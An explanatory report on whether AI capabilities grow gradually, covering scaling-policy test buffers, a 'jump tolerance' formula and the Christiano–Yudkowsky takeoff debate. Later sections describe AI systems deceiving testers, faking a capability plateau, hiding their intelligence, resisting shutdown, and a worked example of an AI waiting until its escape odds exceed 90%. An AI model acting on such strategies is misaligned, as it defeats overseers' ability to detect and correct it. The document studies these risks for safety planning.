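# Gradual capability growth as a hidden premise of AI safety measures

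## The premise and the measures that rest on it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, and the governments that oversee them, manage the dangers mostly through a repeated cycle. A company builds a somewhat stronger system, tests it, adds protections if the results show they are needed, and then builds the next one. This approach assumes that AI abilities grow in small steps, which lets people notice a new danger and respond to it. If abilities rise in one large step, the danger is already present by the time testing reveals it. Researchers call this assumption continuity, or gradual capability growth, and they disagree about whether it holds.

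In this report, a decision point is a moment when a developer or government tests a system and can still change course. The capability step is the increase in what AI systems can do between one decision point and the next. A jump is a capability step much larger than anyone would have expected from the trend in inputs or earlier results.

The premise that capabilities grow gradually usually goes unstated. It became apparent in 2024 at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) had promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better methods. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still about a factof of six in effective compute short of the dangerous level.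 Because this safety buffer was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, a model that did not trigger a warning at one test would be tested again before it became dangerous.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed its shortfalls. Its tests in one domain "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". Anthropic could not predict the buffer with any confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough guesses. It judged the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving "more smoothly with scale", and added that it might need quantitative predictions later.

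The 2023 reasoning depends on that smoothness. It holds that if Anthropic tests at every fourfold increase in compute, and the tests give a warning at a sixth of the dangerous level, Anthropic will stop in time. This works only if each fourfold increase adds roughly as much new ability as the last one did. Suppose a model of a certain size is no help at all with some dangerous task, and a model with twice the compute can do all of it. No test will then give a warning at a sixth of the dangerous size, because a model of that size has no ability to detect. Anthropic set out the interval and the buffer in its 2023 protocol without arguing for smoothness. It wrote the premise down only after the measurement had failed and it needed another reason for confidence.

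A hidden premise is a claim that an argument needs but does not state. Such a claim may well be true, and capability growth may have been gradual for Anthropic's models in 2024, but people do not check claims they have not noticed making. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the version that replaced the original, testers make informal forecasts of how results will change before the next round of testing. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that it had to improve these forecasts before it could rely on them to judge risk. It has since rewritten the policy again.

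### How developers build and measure a model

Systems such as Claude and ChatGPT run on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes.

Training a leading model is expensive, so developers do it in a few big runs, and new abilities tend to come in jumps. Anthropic gave this as a reason for wanting a buffer, saying that models come in "discrete sizes" and that testing one halfway through training takes effort and may give misleading results, because the model has not yet gone through the later stages that bring out its skills.

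Those later stages, called post-training, are further and usually much cheaper rounds of training that teach the model to follow instructions, reason at length or use tools such as a web browser. Better prompts and better software around the model add further ability without a new training run. In 2023 Anthropic counted a model as having reached the next danger level if extra post-training, at less than 1% of the training cost, would get it there.

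A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Tests for dangerous capabilities often take the same form, with additional probing by experts.

Effective compute combines bigger training runs and better methods in one measure, the amount of compute the old methods would have needed to reach the same performance. If a developer trains with three times the compute and finds a method that gets three times as much out of each unit, effective compute rises ninefold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses these numbers to illustrate a year of progress. Because these gains multiply, growth is easiest to count in doublings. A 4x rise is two doublings, and a 9x rise is a little over three.

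Developers cannot measure effective compute directly. They infer it from performance, which Anthropic planned in 2024 to track on data from fields such as coding and science. A new method can therefore make effective compute rise sharply while the number of chips stays the same. A dangerous skill can also improve suddenly while general performance rises slowly, and the estimate of effective compute would not reflect the change. Anthropic called effective compute a fairly new concept and its measurement an open research question.

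### Gradual in what?

People who call AI progress gradual may mean that systems improve at a steady pace from month to month. They may mean that ability rises in step with compute and research effort, without sudden jumps, however fast those inputs grow. Or they may mean that the test results developers see in one round are a fair guide to the next.

Progress can be smooth relative to inputs but speed up sharply in calendar time. In a hypothetical laboratory, each doubling of effective compute adds the same amount of ability. A doubling takes six months in the first year, but only one month by the third, when AI systems do much of the research. A safety committee that meets every six months would therefore see effective compute grow 2x between meetings in the first year and 64x in the third.

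*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) assumes that capabilities grow roughly smoothly with inputs, but explicitly does not assume any limit on how fast they grow in calendar time. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* similarly distinguishes growth that follows one steep curve from growth that switches abruptly to a new mode.

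Smooth growth in inputs does not guarantee smooth growth in test scores either. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all go right, and a model gets any single step right 50% of the time. If each doubling of effective compute adds ten percentage points to that rate, the model gets a step right 90% of the time after four doublings. Its score on the whole task, which is the single-step rate multiplied by itself ten times, goes 0.1%, 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7%, 34.9%. A tester who saw only the whole-task scores would report almost nothing for two doublings and then a surge, which single-step measurements would have let them anticipate.

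Test scores can also jump without any change in the model. Anthropic also reported in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic thought the resulting underestimate was probably small. If such an underestimate is large, the score jumps when someone adds the missing technique.

### What each measure assumes

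Five kinds of safety measure depend on the size of the step between decision points, though not on the same kind of smoothness.

| Measure | Decision points | What it assumes about the step between them |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic testing: running dangerous-capability tests at set intervals | Each round of tests, after a set rise in compute or a set number of months | No dangerous ability goes from undetectable to usable within one interval |
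| Responsible scaling: tying capability thresholds to required safeguards | Each test result that shows a model near a threshold | The model that trips the alarm is still short of the danger, and the safeguards will be ready before a model gets there |
| Staged deployment: releasing a system to widening circles of users | Each widening of the circle | Trouble shows up among the few users while it is still small, and resembles the trouble that many users would cause |
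| Iterative alignment: making each system safe with methods tested, and partly carried out, by the one before | Each new generation of model | Methods that worked on the older system still work on the newer one, and the older system can still check its work |
| Regulation by threshold: attaching legal duties to models above a fixed number, often an amount of training compute | Each model that crosses the number, and each revision of the number | Models cross the number before they become dangerous, and lawmakers can revise it before it goes stale |

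Responsible scaling is the most explicit of the five measures. Anthropic has described its version as a set of if-then rules under which, if a system exhibits certain dangerous capabilities, the company will not deploy it or train more powerful ones until certain safeguards are in place. Most such policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, follow this pattern. The rules depend on someone checking for those capabilities at the right time, so periodic testing is part of the policies.

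It is difficult to choose when to reassess a model. One developer promised to do so whenever its models showed "meaningful new capabilities". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, objects that this schedule depends on noticing jumps in capability. By the time anyone notices a jump, it may be too large for the planned protections to handle. The review instead recommends assessing models frequently on a fixed schedule. This removes the need to notice a jump before testing, but doesn't address jumps that happen between scheduled tests.

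Iterative alignment is, in theory, the measure that best withstands fast growth. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that if progress is continuous, groups of weaker systems could supervise a stronger one even during very fast growth, because each new system would be only slightly stronger than its supervisors. If progress were discontinuous, the gap between supervisor and supervised would be too wide, and the method would probably fail. Regulation withstands fast growth worst because legislatures need time to act, and smooth growth in compute helps them little if it takes only weeks.

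### Jump tolerance

How big a surprise can a measure take? Consider the unluckiest timing. A model sits just below the alarm level on the day of a test, and passes. Growth continues until the next test, which raises the alarm. People then need time to decide what to do and to put safeguards in place, and capabilities keep growing while they work. All that growth has to fit inside the safety buffer. Whatever room remains is the jump tolerance, the largest unforecast jump that the measure can absorb and still do its work:

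**jump tolerance = safety buffer − growth between tests − growth during the response time**

Every term is in doublings of effective compute. In symbols, let *b* be the buffer as a multiple (16 for a 16x buffer), *I* the number of months between tests, *R* the response time in months, and *D* the doubling time, the number of months in which effective compute doubles. Then

**J = log₂(b) − I/D − R/D**

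Suppose, for illustration, that the buffer is a 16x increase in effective compute, or four doublings. Effective compute doubles every three months, the developer tests every three months, and safeguards take six months to arrive. Growth between tests uses up one doubling, and growth while the safeguards are being prepared uses up two more. One doubling remains, so the measure can withstand a sudden doubling of effective compute but no larger jump.

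In this example, response time limits the tolerance more than test frequency does. Testing monthly instead of quarterly raises the tolerance only to one and two-thirds. Halving the response time to three months, while still testing quarterly, raises it to two. Even daily tests would not raise it above two if safeguards still took six months.

If growth in the original example speeds up smoothly until a doubling takes six weeks, growth between tests uses two doublings and the response uses four. The buffer is only four doublings, so the tolerance is minus two. Fast growth uses up the same buffer as a sudden jump, so the developer will overshoot even without a jump, meaning that it trains a system past a capability threshold before the safeguards are ready.

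If the developer pauses training when the alarm sounds, as Anthropic promised in 2023 to do whenever the required measures were not in place, the response term falls towards zero for its own models. The tolerance in the original example then rises from one doubling to three. The pause does not stop competitors, and it stops improvements in post-training and prompting only if it covers those as well.

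The formula's guarantee holds even for the worst timing. A model that was far below the alarm level at its last test has more room than the formula allows, so a jump beyond the tolerance may still do no harm. The formula is also only as accurate as its first term, the buffer, which Anthropic could not measure in 2024. For staged deployment or iterative alignment, the buffer is even harder to define. It would be something like the range of abilities over which a small group of users still reveals the problems to come, or over which an older system can still check a newer one. In these cases the formula helps identify what matters but cannot yet produce a figure.

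### Small, large and extreme jumps

Three sizes of unforecast jump are useful as yardsticks:

- A **small jump** is a surprise of up to 4x in effective compute, or two doublings.
- A **large jump** is about 100x, or between six and seven doublings. That is roughly the distance between one numbered generation of OpenAI's GPT models and the next.
- An **extreme jump** is a single step from today's assistants to systems that replace all human economic work. Shah and colleagues use a case like this to mark the limit of their own approach, since a step of that size would very likely bring some major problem that nobody had foreseen.

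Anthropic's 2024 policy, as quoted in the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, put the average rise in effective training compute between 2018 and 2024 at around 35x a year. At that rate, a small jump equals a little under five months of ordinary progress, and a large jump equals a little over fifteen months. At the 9x a year in Anthropic's more recent illustration, the same jumps equal nearly eight months and about two years. Anthropic adds that if progress doubled in speed, 9x would become 81x a year. Twelve months of continuous growth would then add almost as much as a large jump.

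An extreme jump has no agreed size in doublings. Shah and colleagues cite a 2023 growth model by Tom Davidson. Its median estimate is that about four orders of magnitude of effective compute, or some thirteen doublings, separate AI that can automate 20% of human cognitive labour from AI that can automate nearly all of it. An extreme jump would cross a gap of about that size in one step.

The hypothetical developer, with its tolerance of one doubling, cannot absorb even the full small jump. To absorb a large jump without reacting any faster, it would need a buffer of about 800x. Its alarm would then have to go off more than two years before the danger, for a model that may show no sign of the dangerous skill. No buffer would work for an extreme jump, because the jump starts from today's assistants and the alarm would already have to be ringing.

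## The view that steps will stay small enough to learn from

Anyone who relies on testing and responding is assuming that AI capabilities will not make an extreme jump. Many researchers think this assumption is probably right, mainly because of how technology usually develops when many people compete to build it.

### A slightly worse version comes first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) asked what the world will look like just before someone builds an AI system powerful enough to transform it. Researchers call the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more powerful systems "takeoff". Some expected a fast takeoff, in which the world looks ordinary until one group builds the decisive system. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, meaning that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

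A slow takeoff in this sense would still be an upheaval. Output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, while output growing 3% a year takes more than two decades to double. Christiano expected annual growth to reach something like 50% years, rather than months, before it reached 100%.

He reasoned that a worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. The slightly worse AI would be almost as useful, and its owners would use it to gain nearly as much economic growth and military power. If that is right, people will have tested, used and had trouble with earlier systems before the decisive one is built.

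Chimpanzees are the obvious counterexample to the claim that a slightly worse version of something will be almost as useful. Their brains are much like ours, yet they have built nothing comparable to human civilisation. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build civilisations, which came as a side effect. In his view, progress tends to be smooth on whatever a process is optimising and can be abrupt on everything else. AI developers optimise for usefulness, so usefulness should rise smoothly.

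This reply weakens the case for safety testing. Abilities such as deceiving testers or designing pathogens are by-products of AI development, as civilisation was a by-product of evolution, so by Christiano's own reasoning they could improve very fast while overall usefulness climbs steadily. His argument works better for dangerous abilities that are closely related to a commercial skill. For example, developers want models that write good code, and much of that skill carries over to finding security flaws.

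Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden jump, disputed the claim that a slightly worse system would be almost as useful. He argued in a discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have less than a tenth of the impact. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, added little to earlier AI techniques but still broke the trend in Go performance.

Yudkowsky also doubted that economic output would show that powerful AI was approaching. He noted that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so designing vaccines faster would change little. This is a good reason not to use economic growth as an alarm. Capabilities could rise in small steps while slow adoption keeps output on its old trend, so a safety team would need to measure capabilities directly.

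### Approximate continuity at Google DeepMind

Shah and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team, turned the premise of smooth growth with inputs into an explicit planning assumption, which they call approximate continuity. It covers only general AI capabilities, so it leaves room for sudden gains in narrow skills. The authors can live with surprises on three conditions:

- The model does not go from completely incapable of a task to reliably capable in one step.
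- Surprises are rare enough for developers to handle each one at reasonable expense.
- The gain stays within a narrow skill, so that the model's other weaknesses still limit what it can do in practice.

They think a moderately large jump is tolerable because severe harm usually depends on complex plans, which require reliable performance. But reliability on long tasks can improve quickly. On the ten-step task described earlier, raising the single-step success rate from 90% to 99% raises the whole-task score from 35% to 90%. A moderate gain on single steps can therefore produce the change that their first condition excludes.

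Approximate continuity lets the authors prepare only for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in model scale. They defer the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and of AI systems that edit their own weights. They expect to see such risks coming, provided that safety research speeds up along with everything else. They add that developers still need foresight, and that continuity only justifies using trends as one source of it. Less predictable gains require wider safety margins, and at some point adequate protection becomes impractical.

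#### The evidence for it

Shah and colleagues take their historical evidence from a search by Katja Grace and colleagues for episodes of extremely rapid technological progress. It found several cases in which one advance equalled more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure. Grace and colleagues judged such cases rare, given how widely they had looked. Shah and colleagues attribute this rarity to the way large research fields divide their work. If progress needs many parts to work together, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks, and if the parts can substitute for each other, their ups and downs average out.

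Results on broad benchmarks also suggest continuity. One study predicted average scores to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in compute. This margin is wide, since a forecast of 40% would be compatible with a result of 60%. Another study used models trained with a twentieth of the compute to predict the average error across 17 tasks to within one point.

Individual tasks are less predictable, though the paper reports only a few cases where a model went from chance to above 90% in one iteration of scaling. GPT-3 did so on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 on a puzzle that researchers had chosen because language models tend to get it wrong. Each model used roughly ten or more times the compute of its predecessor. Training models of intermediate size could have made these gains look less abrupt, but it costs money. The evidence for continuity is therefore stronger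 for developers who scale up in small increments than for those who skip sizes.

Some researchers attribute most sudden gains to all-or-nothing scoring, and find smoother trends when they give partial credit. Shah and colleagues avoid relying on this explanation because success at the whole task is often what matters in practice, and researchers may identify the smoother measure only after they have seen the sudden gain.

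The paper also notes that most of these studies vary the size of a model and leave the software and prompts around it unchanged. If someone outside the company discovered a technique that greatly improved a publicly released model, users everywhere would gain abilities that no safety test had covered. Smooth scaling curves do not rule this out, because the improvement would not come from training a new model.

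Finally, they consider specific reasons why future AI might break the pattern. They find a threshold effect most compelling, such as a level of coherent reasoning that unlocks many abilities at once. For instance, prompting a model to reason step by step helps only models above a certain size. Past that size, however, the average benefit grows smoothly, and they expect most thresholds to have little effect.

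#### What happens if it is false, or if progress is very fast

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if a paradigm shift led to AI that did not rest on learning and search with ever more compute, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to fundamentally reconsider their approach. If progress simply stalled, much of their work would become less relevant, but the danger would also be less of a concern.

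The assumption allows very fast progress as long as the inputs are growing just as fast. In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, a 2025 podcast interview, Filan asked Albanie, a co-author who worked mainly on the assumptions, how people could learn from experiments if progress were that fast. Albanie replied that the company would keep projecting its safety buffers forward and run its checks closer together as progress accelerated, and that progress would have to stop if it could not do the checks in time.

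Filan gave the example of a company whose protections will hold for the next doubling of research input. By the time input has grown 1.3-fold, the company has worked out the protections for the following stage. Albanie agreed with this description. The schedule leaves a margin of 2 divided by 1.3, or about 1.5x. An unexpected jump in capability equivalent to more than 1.5x growth in input would exceed what the existing protections can handle, and the margin is smaller if the new protections take time to install.

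Filan then supposed that these milestones arrived every three days, and later every day and a half, too fast for human staff. Albanie accepted that AI systems would have to do much of the safety work. He also thought it highly plausible that the company would be unable to make a strong case for continuing, and that this would hold progress back. So in the fastest scenarios, the plan depends on AI systems that people can trust with safety research, and on a company willing to stop when those systems fall short.

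### Learning by release

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses the premise as a reason to release its systems. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it argued for learning from successive releases. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. In 2025 OpenAI said it had come to expect a series of systems rather than one decisive AGI moment. Experience with weaker systems would be poor preparation for a single decisive moment, but in a series, each system helps people prepare for the next.

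*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay by people outside OpenAI, attributes to OpenAI the stronger belief that the safest route is to reach AGI soon and then progress gradually. Its authors tried to make the best case for this belief and found the case stronger than they had expected.

A common argument for building AI soon is that it avoids a buildup of unused chips. If developers held back while factories kept producing, someone could later use all the accumulated chips at once and take a very large step in capability. When developers use chips as they arrive, the next step has to wait for more of them. This argument applies to compute but not to methods, which can improve without new chips. Building soon also leaves less time to prepare.

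Shah and colleagues recognise another advantage of release: a model's users, between them, will probably find any abilities the company overlooked. But they can only do so in models the company releases, and if an ability is dangerous enough, it is already harmful for users to discover it.

### Continuity without safety

Jan Kulveit, in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), explains why so much depends on this premise. Continuity implies that there will be intermediate systems, such as AI that is fairly general but bad at long-term planning, or AI that tries to deceive people but does it clumsily. Developers could then try alignment methods on systems that are not yet lethal, and would get more than one attempt. They could also test every new model for signs of deception and slow down when those signs increase.

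Kulveit also argues that continuity does not solve the problem. He imagines a world in which people align each human-level system almost perfectly, and no single test fails along the way, yet they still end up powerless and with no idea what is going on.

He also expects things to get weird before they get extremely weird. Politics, relations between countries and daily life may all change while AI is still only moderately capable. This is a problem for safety plans, because a company that writes a policy today assumes it will have working regulators, reliable information and roughly the same competitors when warning signs appear. If progress is continuous, those conditions may have changed by then. In a sudden takeoff, institutions would still be as their designers left them, but there would be no time to use them.

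In the comments on *Continuity Assumptions*, one reader asked how continuity would help if a system goes from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit answered that the developer still chooses whether to keep training, and with sensible oversight would notice and stop. Another reader objected that a misaligned system might fake a plateau at around human level. Continuity supplies the intermediate stages, but Kulveit's answer also requires automatic monitoring that is built before training starts, works within hours, and cannot be fooled by the system.

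### Where competition makes steps small, and where it does not

Competition limits some jumps in capability. When several companies spend heavily on similar methods, each has a reason to sell any improvement it finds, and none can easily get far ahead with ideas that the others also have. A single breakthrough then matters less, since rivals have already made most of the easy gains. This is a good reason to expect the general usefulness of commercial products to grow in small steps.

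Steady growth in effective compute is a weaker reason to expect small steps for outsiders than for a company's own staff. Suppose effective compute doubles every three months and a company keeps its best models to itself for a year. Its staff see four steps of 2x, while a regulator who sees only released models faces one step of 16x. Competition for customers pushes companies to release early. But a model that speeds up AI research may be worth more as a private tool than as a product, and competition then rewards keeping it in-house. Small steps inside the company help only if someone there tests the model at each step and has the power to stop development.

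The argument could also fail if progress depends on a single missing ingredient. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor. An hour before it sustained a chain reaction, the pile of uranium and graphite was almost able to, but it had no useful output. Christiano concedes that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception to his historical pattern.

The bottleneck argument of Shah and colleagues also allows for a sudden jump. If progress needs many parts and only one is missing, whoever supplies it gets the benefit of all the others at once. Shah and colleagues also accept that a radically different training technique could abruptly outperform existing ones, though they think this unlikely.

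Christiano responds by asking why AI should depend on a secret ingredient when most technologies improve through many partial solutions. Expecting gradual progress is a reasonable default, but it is a judgement about odds. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. A company that shared his view and relied only on measures that need small steps would be accepting something like a one-in-three chance that those measures fail.

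## The view that the decisive step will be a jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the usual safety measures will fail when they matter most, because no earlier system will have prepared anyone for the decisive one. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to control AI smarter than people. Yudkowsky's paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) examines how much extra ability a mind gains from extra investment in thinking. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists his reasons for expecting attempts to control such AI to fail. The two men's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes their case to the general public.

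Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic about alignment, meaning getting an AI to pursue what its builders intend, because they don't expect people to be able to retry after failing. They don't claim that the problem is beyond human science. Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) compares alignment with other scientific fields that people have mastered. Yudkowsky thinks that with a hundred years and unlimited retries, people would find out which ideas work.

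Their argument runs as follows:

1. General ability may arrive as a package, so that a system becomes good at many things within a short time, including things it never trained for.
2. Abilities carry over to new situations better than the values that developers have trained into a system.
3. Some system will be the first that can defeat the people overseeing it. If its values are wrong, nobody gets a second attempt.
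4. Lessons from weaker systems therefore fail at the one moment when people need them.

Someone who expects smooth growth can reject the package and still accept the rest.

### General ability as a package

Soares expects that some team will eventually have an AI that can handle problems far outside its training. He expects it to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less by itself. It may need no special training for its greatest feats, just as humans reached the Moon without first evolving to be better at rocket engineering. He calls this moment the "sharp left turn".

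Soares argues that many abilities would come together because thinking accurately about one subject has a lot in common with thinking accurately about any other. Systems learn the same lessons from very different training tasks, much as every problem about sharing out apples teaches the same arithmetic. Training keeps pushing systems towards one general way of thinking, and a system that has enough of it picks up new subjects easily, without having to rewrite its own code. Soares notes that humans left the other animals far behind even though they can't redesign their brains.

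Yudkowsky's main evidence for a jump is human evolution. People with machines broke sharply with what animals had achieved in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. Christiano replied that evolution was not trying to produce civilisation. In their 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky answered that natural selection works by adding a modest number of genes to what is already there. If that was enough to turn an ape into something that could build a nuclear plant, he argued, then there are designs in which a small change brings a great many abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

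This shows that a jump is possible, but how likely it is depends on the kind of AI that developers build. Yudkowsky said that the training behind today's models memorises vast numbers of shallow patterns, which makes the models broad but not deep, and he conceded that this path is somewhat more gradual than the one evolution took. He worried that someone would discover the deeper kind of ability before the shallow kind had time to transform the economy.

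*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* agrees with Christiano and adds that intelligence shot up when evolution, which had selected for it only indirectly, briefly selected for it directly. On this reading, the sudden change was in what evolution selected for, and AI developers have no similar change ahead of them.

Soares also reports the objection that humans owe their lead to culture, and that an AI raised in human culture would gain no such lead over us. He replies only that refusing to believe in the hard problem is a sure way to avoid solving it, which is a fair warning about the consequences of being wrong but doesn't answer the objection. The human lead is a single historical case that fits several explanations, so it can't justify much confidence about whether there will be a jump.

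### Values that do not keep up

The argument about values draws on the same history. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors on a single criterion, how many copies of their genes survived. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their environment that helped their genes survive. Later, people became able to reason about genes, but they did not start eating for the sake of their genes, and they invented contraception.

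In Yudkowsky's account, the link between human desires and reproduction survived even the arrival of farming, some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise. It broke near the end, during a burst of new technology, when many of the conditions that had sustained it disappeared at once. A late failure like this should worry anyone who relies on a good test record.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that abilities and values differ in how they are corrected. If a system has a false belief, its predictions fail and training fixes the belief. Nothing comparable fixes a wrong goal that produces the right behaviour in every training case. Suppose that in training, doing what the developers want always wins their approval, and nothing else does. A system whose only goal is approval then gets the same scores as one whose goal is to do what the developers want. Their behaviour differs only when they can win approval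 by deceiving people.

Soares illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains its systems to pursue objectives described in English, let certain characters in a game remove them from play, avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and answer moral questions correctly. All of this works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the systems become generally capable. The training that stopped them from persuading themselves that bad situations are unlikely still holds, because avoiding wishful thinking is part of thinking well. The training to accept shutdown fails, because a system that has been switched off can achieve almost none of its goals.

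Soares concedes that human developers, who can foresee this and adjust, have a better chance than natural selection had. In a follow-up post, he reviews a range of research proposals and argues that the field was neglecting the problem. Yudkowsky expects critics to say that computer training passes on its lessons more faithfully than genes do. He replies that they are setting aside the only known case in which such a process produced general intelligence.

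That case is weaker than he suggests in one respect. Natural selection acted only on reproductive success, whereas developers can question a system, study it and retrain it. But this helps only as far as they can recognise a wrong goal, and Yudkowsky says no one has a general method for checking what goals a system has, as opposed to how it behaves.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the debate, also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities do. It traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about whether AI systems will act on their own or under supervision, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. Supervision matters for safety measures because people can keep correcting a supervised system when it encounters something new, while a system that works alone for long stretches will encounter many new situations before anyone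 checks it.

### A test that nobody can repeat

Yudkowsky puts most of the danger in what he calls the "first critical try", the first time someone runs a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. His examples include a system that can manipulate people through any two-way channel, and one that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but they can't learn from a fatal mistake on this try.

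This rules out the ordinary method of machine learning at the level of capability where it would be most useful. Developers normally run a system, observe its errors and adjust it. They can't let a system kill its operators and then train it not to, so they have to do alignment training under safe conditions and hope that it carries over to dangerous ones.

One objection is that by then a state or another large organisation will have a slightly weaker AI and will be able to stop any single system from taking control of the future. Soares again answers with the evolutionary record, so his reply is only as strong as the case for the package. Yudkowsky's point about competitors holds up better. He estimates that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. A careful developer that stops can avoid making the critical try itself, but it can't prevent others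 from making it.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith criticises a central argument of the 2025 book. His preferred path to safety involves controlling both an AI's options and its motivations well enough for people to use its labour. If developers can restrict what a system can do, its values need not be perfect, and it could not defeat them until later.

The argument also assumes that failure is total. If a misaligned system could do serious damage and still be stopped, people would get the second attempt Yudkowsky says they won't get. Gradual growth ought to produce such systems. He answers that a system that could still be stopped would have good reason to do nothing.

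### Lessons from weaker systems

Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear for the first time at dangerous levels of ability. A weak system has no realistic option of overthrowing its developers, so they cannot observe what it would do with one. Developers could try to provoke such problems early, in the laboratory. He says this would be enough only if they foresaw every dangerous problem, produced each one in advance, and found solutions that still worked when the problems arose in dangerously capable systems.

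He singles out the problem of a system that deliberately changes its behaviour to look better aligned than it is. If this kind of deception appears about midway through the sequence of problems, developers will face the remaining half or so while studying systems whose good behaviour they can't take at face value.

A commenter on the 2025 review *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* argued that the capabilities of current models have scaled fairly smoothly, so developers learn from each generation and can add whatever was missing to the training data or to the written specification of how the model should behave. The commenter allowed that AI systems improving themselves, especially with no human involved, could change this. The reply restated the argument, admittedly uncharitably, as a claim that no sharp left turn will ever come because none has come yet.

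The commenter's evidence counts against the claim that abilities come as a package, since one would expect smooth scaling if they came separately. It is much weaker evidence about values, because Soares predicted in 2022 that systems would score better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, creating a false sense of security.

He also admitted that sceptics are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late, because he thinks most of the warning evidence has already appeared. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing systems pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he couldn't specify those levels in advance. This also weakens his own case. If he expects to see the same things as his opponents until the end, good behaviour can't refute his view, but nothing before the end can confirm it either, so his confidence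 has to rest on the argument alone.

### Abrupt danger on a smooth curve

Yudkowsky claimed both that capability itself jumps and that the conditions for safety change abruptly while capability rises smoothly. People often conflate these claims, but his argument for the second does not require a jump on any benchmark.

In his example, an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators will come before one that can hide everything, perhaps by only two hours. The earlier AI takes no hostile action because it would get caught. The later one strikes because a gain of a few percentage points in ability has reversed the incentives.

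Steady improvement could look like a jump to testers. Suppose an AI's goals differ from its developers' goals. It values escaping their control at 100, getting caught in the attempt at 0, and staying quiet for now at 90, since a better chance may come. It will therefore attempt escape only when its chance of success is above 90%. Suppose also that this chance rises by 12 points with each new model, from 50% to 62%, 74%, 86% and 98%. Testers see no misconduct from the first four models, and then the fifth makes an attempt that will almost certainly succeed.

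An alarm triggered by misconduct therefore has no safety buffer, because it sounds only once the danger has arrived. In the jump tolerance formula, the first term is zero and the tolerance is negative, however often the developer tests. Staged deployment and iterative alignment are the most affected, since both rely on problems appearing while they are small. Tests of ability are less affected, because skill at concealment rises steadily through all five models, and a tester who measured it would have advance warning of the danger. This works only if the models do their best, and Yudkowsky warns that a sufficiently aware system could also hide its intelligence. Limits on training compute don't depend on the model's behaviour, but they can't be used to find the dangerous level.

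The calculation depends heavily on the value of staying quiet. If a system expects its developers to replace it soon, waiting may be worth only 30. The first model would then make an attempt at odds of 50%, and the developers would catch it half the time. An overconfident system would also act too early. So the clumsy deceivers that Kulveit hopes to learn from could well appear, but developers can't rely on their appearing, and the absence of caught attempts might mean only that the systems are waiting.

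Yudkowsky doubts that people would make good use of such a warning anyway. In his main scenario, the operators notice that a system avoids things they would object to and are pleased with it. If they do become alarmed, he expects them to try to align the system and fail, while somebody else goes ahead.

Yudkowsky also thinks a company might hide gradual progress from outsiders and wait if its AI is impressive enough to attract unwelcome attention but not yet powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe.

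### Looking for a test

In their 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to turn all this into predictions. Christiano expected that once AI matched human output in a field, its impact would double in about a year, not in weeks. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, would earn less than $10 million a year at first and then double its income annually. He expected investment to reach trillions of dollars before any catastrophe, which would make it hard for one laboratory to surprise the rest.

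Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. The decisive system could be a prototype that nobody had ever sold. The company that built it might also have the technology for a true self-driving car that was still a few years from regulatory approval.

These futures differ mainly at the end, which makes them hard to bet on. Christiano wanted to look for sudden leaps in the income from AI products. Yudkowsky replied that regulation can stop a very capable system from earning anything, and that competition can keep earnings low even when the product is valuable. Neither would have been surprised if Codex had stagnated. They came closest to a bet on world output. Christiano thought it very likely to grow by 10% in some year before a catastrophe and Yudkowsky thought that would be hard, but Yudkowsky could win such a bet only when the world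 ended.

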